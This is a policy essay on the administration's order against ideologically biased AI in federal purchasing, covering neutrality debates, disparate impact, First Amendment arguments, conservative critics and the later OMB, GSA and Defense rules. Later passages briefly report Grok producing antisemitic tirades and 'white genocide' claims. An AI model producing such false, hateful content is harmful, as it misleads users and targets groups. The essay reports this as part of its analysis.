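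Yet Anthropic admits that its approach to ethics is "not fully neutral", and hopes to be neutral only "to the degree that neutrality makes sense as an ideal". The new constitution makes Rufo's example out of date but supports his general point that developers cannot avoid choosing values.

Publishing such a document is the kind of disclosure the order is meant to encourage. In a 2023 interview, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that politicians would soon focus on the values of AI systems, and said his company's method would help "because we can just write down the values" (Gulf News, *Anthropic gave 'Claude' a set of written moral values*). Rufo later used those written values as evidence against Anthropic. If agencies do the same, developers will have a reason to publish less or to publish something blander.

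### Whether a model with values can be neutral

Some on the free-market right believe that if every developer must choose values, "neutral" may just mean the values the government prefers. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, for example, told The American Bazaar that neutrality in AI models is "really just unworkable", and that companies will change their speech to suit "the political requirements of the moment". Sorelle Friedler makes a similar objection from outside the right in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI action plan*, writing that plans to interfere with AI-generated speech "are not neutral".

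The best reply is that a model can have values and still be neutral, because neutrality describes how it treats people. A judge has political opinions but can still apply the same rules to both sides. A model can likewise put as much effort into an essay for gun control as into one against it, and hold both to the same standard of evidence. The developer then discloses any judgments that remain. This approach is itself a choice of values, since it puts fairness ahead of persuasion, but people with very different politics can accept it. An agency can also test for it with paired prompts.

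Even with this reply, someone still has to decide which questions deserve two sides. Almost nobody wants a balanced answer on whether slavery was wrong, while many people want one on abortion. Anthropic tells Claude to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus", which is sensible but leaves the developer to decide what counts as consensus. This kind of neutrality is a matter of degree, and supporters would do better to defend it as one.

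Ideological neutrality is harder to reconcile with some of supporters' other aims. Rufo asks whether developers will align AI "with an ideological agenda, or with America's national interest", which implies that the national interest is not ideological. But Americans often disagree about what the national interest is. A model that favored or opposed tariffs on the grounds that this served the national interest would be taking a side.

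A similar tension appears at the Heritage Foundation. Kara Frederick, then the director of its technology center, called for AI built on "genuine American values", according to *Some 'Affirmative' Conservative Solutions to Big Tech Dangers* (Pero, 2024). She wanted such models as a defense against Chinese ones that contain "core socialist values". She was speaking a year before the order, so she was not commenting on its text, but the administration uses similar language. Its Action Plan recommends buying only objective models under a heading about protecting "Free Speech and American Values", as AGORA's copy shows.

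These aims are compatible if American values mean things like free speech and open argument. Frederick's list also included transparency and self-government, which fit well with disclosure and even-handed treatment. If the phrase covers more contested beliefs, such as those about religion or the family, a model that promoted them unasked would be as partisan as the ones supporters criticize. Its developer would at least have to disclose that the model promotes them.

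A more recent Heritage Foundation paper, *Technology and the Human Person* (June 2026), suggests another approach. It argues that several competing AIs "can help to avert the specter of a woke AI monopoly". It also defends free speech as a better way to reach the truth than official control, and warns policymakers against acting first and asking questions later. On this view, no single model has to be neutral, because users can compare them. This avoids much of the difficulty with neutrality, but it supports competition more than it supports the order. The paper also calls for ways to "reward truthful AI and punish deceitful or self-serving AI", which would require someone to judge which AIs are truthful.

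### Whether the rule applies to both sides

Even a workable rule can be applied one-sidedly, and critics note that every concept the order names as an example of DEI is associated with the left. A model can accurately explain one of these concepts, systemic racism, but it may also assert as settled fact that systemic racism causes a particular wage gap, which could be wrong or at least overconfident. Or its developer may have told it to assume this cause in every answer about race, which the neutrality principle forbids unless the user can see the instruction. Supporters can defend the order by applying it only to the assertion and the hidden instruction. But the phrase "incorporation of concepts" is loose enough to cover an accurate explanation of systemic racism too, and a cautious company might train its model to avoid the subject altogether.

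Sacks's remark, reported by Axios, that DEI was "the main one" strengthens this objection. A supporter can answer that laws often arise from one abuse and then apply to all similar ones. The words "such as" make DEI an example, and Vought's omission of them also supports this reading. The strength of this answer depends on whether officials would act against a model that leaned to the right.

Conservative activists had seized on the Gemini images, but after Grok's antisemitic tirades in July 2025, "few right-wing commentators responded", Michigan Public reported. The instructions that xAI blamed were deliberate and had a political slant, so a consistent supporter of the order should object to them at least as much as to Google's tuning. Days after the tirades, the Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

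This is good evidence that many of the order's supporters care more about one kind of bias than others. It is weaker evidence about the order itself, which Trump had not yet signed. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also received contracts of the same size, so the department was not favoring xAI. But a rule this vague depends on the fairness of the people who apply it, and their silence about Grok is a reason to doubt that fairness.

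The Action Plan's proposal to remove misinformation, DEI and climate change from the federal framework on AI risk raises a similar doubt. Removing misinformation may have little effect because, as Georgetown University's CSET pointed out, the framework does not specifically mention it. Supporters also have an argument for dropping the term, which the Heritage paper says governments and technology companies use as a pretext for censorship. Even if that charge is true, it does not explain the removal of climate change, and that removal makes the administration a less convincing judge of which scientific claims are ideological.

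### Disparate impact

Stefan Padfield, director of the Free Enterprise Project at the conservative National Center for Public Policy Research, welcomes the order but thinks it is too narrow. In *Trump Can Un-Woke AI By Addressing Disparate Impact*, he argues that it misses one of the main ways ideology gets into AI, which is disparate impact. Under this legal theory, a policy can be discriminatory if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm.

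Padfield's example is a hiring system that selects more white or Asian applicants than black or Latino ones because of real differences in qualifications. Developers who fear a finding of bias may adjust the data or the results until the groups have equal outcomes, which he describes as "building racial preferences into the code". He wants the order to expressly forbid this.

The example fits the supporters' idea of distortion if the original scores were accurate. But Padfield overstates what the theory demands. US employment law does not simply require equal results, because an employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The original scores may also be wrong. If a system learned from managers' decisions that undervalued black applicants, correcting its scores would make them more accurate.

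The administration later took up much of his argument. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws, which says that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination may "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups (Federal Register, 2025). Vought's memo of the same month lets agencies ask vendors about any changes they made to a model to comply with other governments' rules, which would include state rules. The FTC's proposed statement of July 2026 describes Colorado's law as one that could make companies suppress a correct result to avoid a disparate outcome, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*.

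Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes that Colorado's original law did not expressly require any ideological bias. The state has since repealed and replaced that law. The word "correct" is also harder to apply to a hiring score than to a picture of the Founding Fathers, because the picture can be checked against history, while the score is a prediction of how someone will do in a job. To show that an adjustment made the score false, supporters would need evidence that the unadjusted score predicted performance better, and equally well for each group.

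## The case for acting through government purchasing

The fourth premise is that the government, like any customer, may set conditions on the AI it buys. Rufo makes this point in City Journal, writing that AI companies remain "free to select any operating ideology". Yet he ends the same article by saying that Trump and his advisers have "shifted the direction of artificial intelligence", an industry-wide effect that customers do not usually claim.

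### Whether a customer may try to change the market

A company may be legally free to sell any chatbot it likes and still find it cheaper to build one that suits its biggest customer. If the government bought only fuel-efficient cars, manufacturers might make more of them for everyone, but few people would call that regulation.

The two statements need different justifications. An agency that wants accurate answers for its own staff needs no better reason than any other customer. This doesn't justify changing the chatbots everyone else uses, since other people may want something different. Rufo describes Washington's "enormous influence over technology companies via contracting" as the theory behind the order, which makes the wider influence a purpose, even if supporters could call it a side effect, as with the cars. That purpose is hard to reconcile with the order's statement that the government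 should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market.

The extent of the government's influence is uncertain. Government Executive (2025) expected the order to affect the whole industry because the government buys so much. In FedScoop's *Vetting of ‘ideological bias’ in AI models in new Trump plan*, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics said federal purchasing can put "significant downstream pressure" on product design, especially at smaller firms that rely on government buyers.

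The early chatbot contracts paid the companies almost nothing, though. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) reports that xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 18 months at $0.42 per agency, and that OpenAI had a $1 contract. The companies presumably hope for bigger contracts later. *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (Brennan Center, 2025) describes the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies as an "on-ramp" to more lucrative ones. If so, the government's influence comes mostly from what it might buy in the future.

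The effect on the public also depends on how companies comply. The Brennan Center, a liberal law and policy institute, expects changes made for the government to reach everyone. It argues that a student who asks ChatGPT about climate change will probably get answers similar to those an Environmental Protection Agency employee gets.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, disagreed on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta 2025). He argued that a company can cheaply give the government its own system prompt, but that removing an ideology from a base model, which learns from a vast amount of text, is very hard. He did not discuss post-training, an option between the two. Rozado's work suggests that post-training can shift a model's political lean fairly cheaply, and a company could do this for its government version alone or for all its customers.

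Rozenshtein also described a gentler way the order could influence the market. If companies show they can supply neutral and truthful models to the government, the public may start asking for the same. Rufo would then get his wider influence through public demand, which nobody could fairly call coercion.

### The free-speech objection

Critics say the government is using contracts to control what chatbots tell the public. In a letter on the day Trump signed the order, Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, urged Google's parent company to fight it and called the effort "patently unconstitutional" (Markey, 2025). Secreto, the former Biden official, told the Associated Press that the order resembled China's methods and was "softer but still coercive", because companies would censor themselves to keep federal money.

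The comparison with China doesn't fit the text of Trump's order well. As The Star explains, China's internet regulator audits AI models, approves them before release and makes companies filter out banned subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Trump's order does none of this. Chilson called its ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgments "the exact opposite of the Chinese requirement". This doesn't resolve Secreto's worry about self-censorship, because a company can censor itself even when no subjects are banned.

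Rozenshtein gave the fullest legal defense of the order. The First Amendment stops the government from punishing private speech for its viewpoint, but the government may hold its own views and act on them when it buys things for its own use. It may even fund some speech and not other speech. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the government could fund family planning services on the condition that they exclude abortion counseling, although the Constitution protects such counseling as speech.

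But the government may not use its money to control what a recipient says outside the funded program, and the Court struck down a condition on AIDS funding for this reason. Rozenshtein thinks the order complies with this rule because it covers only the model that the agency buys. A company could sell the public what he called "WokeGPT" and still supply the government with a different model. Before Trump signed the order, some people had feared that it would exclude companies because of their public products, which Rozenshtein said would have been "a huge deal".

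He also saw little problem with the disclosure rules. Courts are wary of laws that force people to speak, but a buyer can reasonably ask what is in a product, and a system prompt is factual information about it.

He concluded that the order is "likely constitutional" in a written analysis excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025). He called the administration "an irrational regime" in the same passage, so supporters can cite him without relying on an ally.

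Rozenshtein defends the order, but he said that if it had "huge spillover effects" on how models answer the general public, someone could make a First Amendment argument against it. He did not expect such effects, but Rufo hopes for them, and Trump urged all American companies to reject "Marxism" in their technology. The more the order changes what models tell the public, as both men want, the harder it becomes to defend as ordinary purchasing, and a challenger could quote them to show that the effects were intended.

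Officials might also apply the order differently from how it is written. Kit Walsh of EFF, the digital rights group, told FedScoop that the government has more freedom in choosing services for its own use, but may not "punish a publisher" for offering AI that conveys ideas it dislikes. The Brennan Center imagines a chatbot's answer going viral and officials threatening the company's contracts until it changes the product. Rozenshtein's argument would not cover such a threat. He also doubted that any large AI company would sue a government it hopes to sell to, so the lack of a lawsuit would not show that companies accept the rule.

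Something close to what the Brennan Center feared happened to Anthropic in 2026. According to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), Trump called the company "radical left" and "woke" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its AI without restrictions. He ordered agencies to stop using its technology for a time, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said he no longer saw it as a threat to national security. The legal newsletter Executive Functions notes that a district court blocked the designation.

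No public evidence shows that officials based any of this on the order. The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, and the political lean of its answers was not the stated issue. The dispute therefore offers little evidence of how agencies apply the two principles. It does show that this administration will use its power as a customer against a company it calls woke, and that it can do so without the order's safeguards, such as a reasonable period to fix a problem.

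### Dissent on the right

Several free-market groups that dislike woke AI, or regulation in general, also criticized the order. R Street, a Washington think tank, considers neutrality a worthy aim but not an enforceable policy. It complained that nobody had formally defined "top-down" or "bias", which leaves "this and future administrations wide leeway" to interpret the rule. Those two terms come from the Action Plan, but the order does not define "partisan" or "ideological" either.

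A later Democratic president could use the rule against conservatives by keeping the neutrality principle, replacing DEI with opposition to climate policy as the example of a dogma, and asking vendors to show that their models were free of it. Supporters might answer, correctly, that such a president could write a new order anyway, but conservatives would find it harder to object after defending the same method. R Street warns that letting the government decide what counts as ideological bias could set "a dangerous precedent".

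R Street also disagrees with Rufo about how powerful the order is. It expects that the order will not change the course of the LLM market or conflict with the First Amendment. It worries more about state laws against algorithmic discrimination, which bind private developers whether or not they sell to the government. That priority is sensible for anyone mainly concerned about government pressure on AI companies.

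Matthew Mittelsteadt of the libertarian Cato Institute was harsher, calling the move against ideological bias the "biggest error" of the order, according to FedScoop. He argued that objectivity is hard to define and that technical attempts to contain bias have not worked. He added that if the policy did shape American models, the companies would lose foreign customers who do not want AI "shaped by a foreign government's whims".

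His technical claim is too strong, since Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that telling models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted. His commercial warning, like Rufo's hopes, depends on whether companies also change the models they offer other customers, which is uncertain. If companies give the government a separate version, foreign customers have little to fear. If they change every version, Rufo gets the wider influence he wants, but this hurts American exports, which the administration says it wants to increase.

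Ike Brannon of the Jack Kemp Foundation accepts the order's aim but proposes another way to reach it. In RealClearMarkets' *Let's Prevent 'Woke AI' Through Evidence, Not Edict*, he argues that defining neutrality from Washington "invites the very politicization the order seeks to prevent". He warns of "compliance theater", in which contractors might work through ideological checklists instead of making their models more accurate. He wants agencies to adopt shared, open tests such as Anthropic's paired prompts, so that companies compete on results that anyone can check.

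Brannon's criticism is the most useful of the conservative ones because it suggests what agencies should do. An agency would still have to use judgment in choosing a test, but if the test is open, outsiders can see that choice and argue with it. The proposal is also compatible with the order, which lets vendors use evaluations to show that they comply.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian group, was more favorable. Its article *Trump's AI Action Plan* called the effort to purge ideological bias from federal procurement a step "in the right direction", but attacked the rest of the administration's AI policy for relying on subsidies, federal building projects and central guidance. The institute wants to get the government out of AI as far as possible and suggests "strict constitutional limits" on federal use, so an order that tells agencies how to buy more AI fits its program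 only in part.

### What the rule became

Chilson predicted that companies would have little trouble meeting the order's actual requirements, and the later rules mostly support his prediction. Vought's December 2025 memo relies on documents that many AI companies already publish, plus a way for users to report bad answers. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* noted that the memo reads more like the rules for high-risk contracts and that the word "woke" appears only in the order's title.

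The memo has several limits that critics of the order rarely mention. Vought exempts national security systems, although he encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where they can. Agencies don't have to apply the rules to models they get under a free, open-source license, but they should check such models before use. Vought also accepts that a company reselling someone else's model may have less information to give. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the head of OMB extends it.

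The main penalty is financial. Agencies should state in each contract that the relevant requirements are material to a vendor's eligibility and payment. This helps an agency end the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

Companies objected more strongly when the General Services Administration (GSA) tried to turn the memo into standard contract terms. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, said that LLMs produce answers based on probability and cannot be perfectly accurate, according to 商傳媒. The alliance asked for a standard of "commercially reasonable efforts". Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, a data analysis company with many government contracts, wanted the agency to withdraw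 the rule, arguing that it could not take responsibility for models it did not control. For the same reason, a coalition of contractors said its members could not generally "guarantee model neutrality".

The agency gave way on much of this. Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the final clause, mandatory from 19 October 2026, includes changes that industry groups had requested. The clause no longer lists the Unbiased AI Principles. Will reports that contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to put accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first and to admit uncertainty. They must also provide documents and testing methods related to the principles if the agency asks.

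Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, greeted the cuts with "Hallelujah" and said they reflected how unworkable the requirement was, "both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which had called the order's standard impossible, thought the shorter clause left less room for political abuse, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

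The clause keeps most of the truth-seeking principle in a softer form, but much less of the neutrality principle. All that remains of neutrality is the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". This phrase is broader than the order in one way, because the order forbids judgments that developers encode intentionally, while a test of a model's answers cannot show what anyone intended. A model that had picked up a political lean from its training data could therefore fail. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, said she did not know exactly what the phrase meant, and worried that officials could label content "ideological" as an excuse not to work with a company.

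The Defense Department followed with guidance dated 20 October 2026, more than seven months after the deadline for agencies to update their policies. John Tenaglia, who oversees the department's contracting policy, told its buyers that compliance is mandatory. According to Harper, Tenaglia gave them templates for choosing which documents to ask for, telling vendors what to submit, and writing the requirements into contracts. Buyers may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

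### Restraint or weak enforcement

There is no public record of an agency using the order to reject a vendor, end a contract or charge a company for the cost of removing its model. Supporters can take this as evidence that the order was never a tool for censorship.

Hickok, who heads policy at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit research group, sees weak enforcement instead. She approves of the goal of unbiased AI in government but finds gaps in the way OMB pursues it:

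- Vendors test their own models. An earlier OMB memo required independent evaluation of AI that agencies buy, but Vought's memo does not mention it.
- Vought does not specify how detailed the documents must be. The model card (a summary of a model's training, abilities and risks) for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias".
- Users' complaints about biased answers may go only to the vendor, which has an interest in ignoring them.
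- Agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most of the leading developers already had contracts.

Some of these gaps are deliberate. The order directs OMB to avoid over-prescription and give vendors latitude, and the resulting rule relies on companies' own documents, as Chilson and other defenders of a light touch wanted. Hickok's remedies, including independent testing and public registers of the AI that agencies buy, would make the rule more demanding, and a conservative could reasonably reject them as too bureaucratic.

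Her evidence about Grok is harder to answer. A coalition that included her group warned OMB that Grok had promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated Holocaust deniers' talking points. These are failures of historical accuracy, which is part of the order's truth-seeking principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a Senate subcommittee that the consequences of selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". When senators asked him about Grok, he said that antisemitic conspiracy answers were the kind of behavior the order was meant to prevent. Yet Hickok found in March 2026 that the administration had taken no action and was expanding its use of Grok, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than 3 million people.

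Hickok could not see how the government's version of Grok behaved, and it may differ from the public one. Officials might therefore have had a good reason not to act, but they have not published any test results that show one. Even under a light-touch rule, someone has to look into a serious and well-documented complaint. If an agency investigates such complaints only when a model leans left, the rule is partisan in practice, even if its wording is neutral.

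Grok's 18-month contract should end around March 2027. Under Vought's memo, agencies should add the new terms to an existing contract, where practicable, before they use any option to extend it. An extension would therefore give officials a clear opportunity to ask xAI for the evidence that Hickok says is missing.
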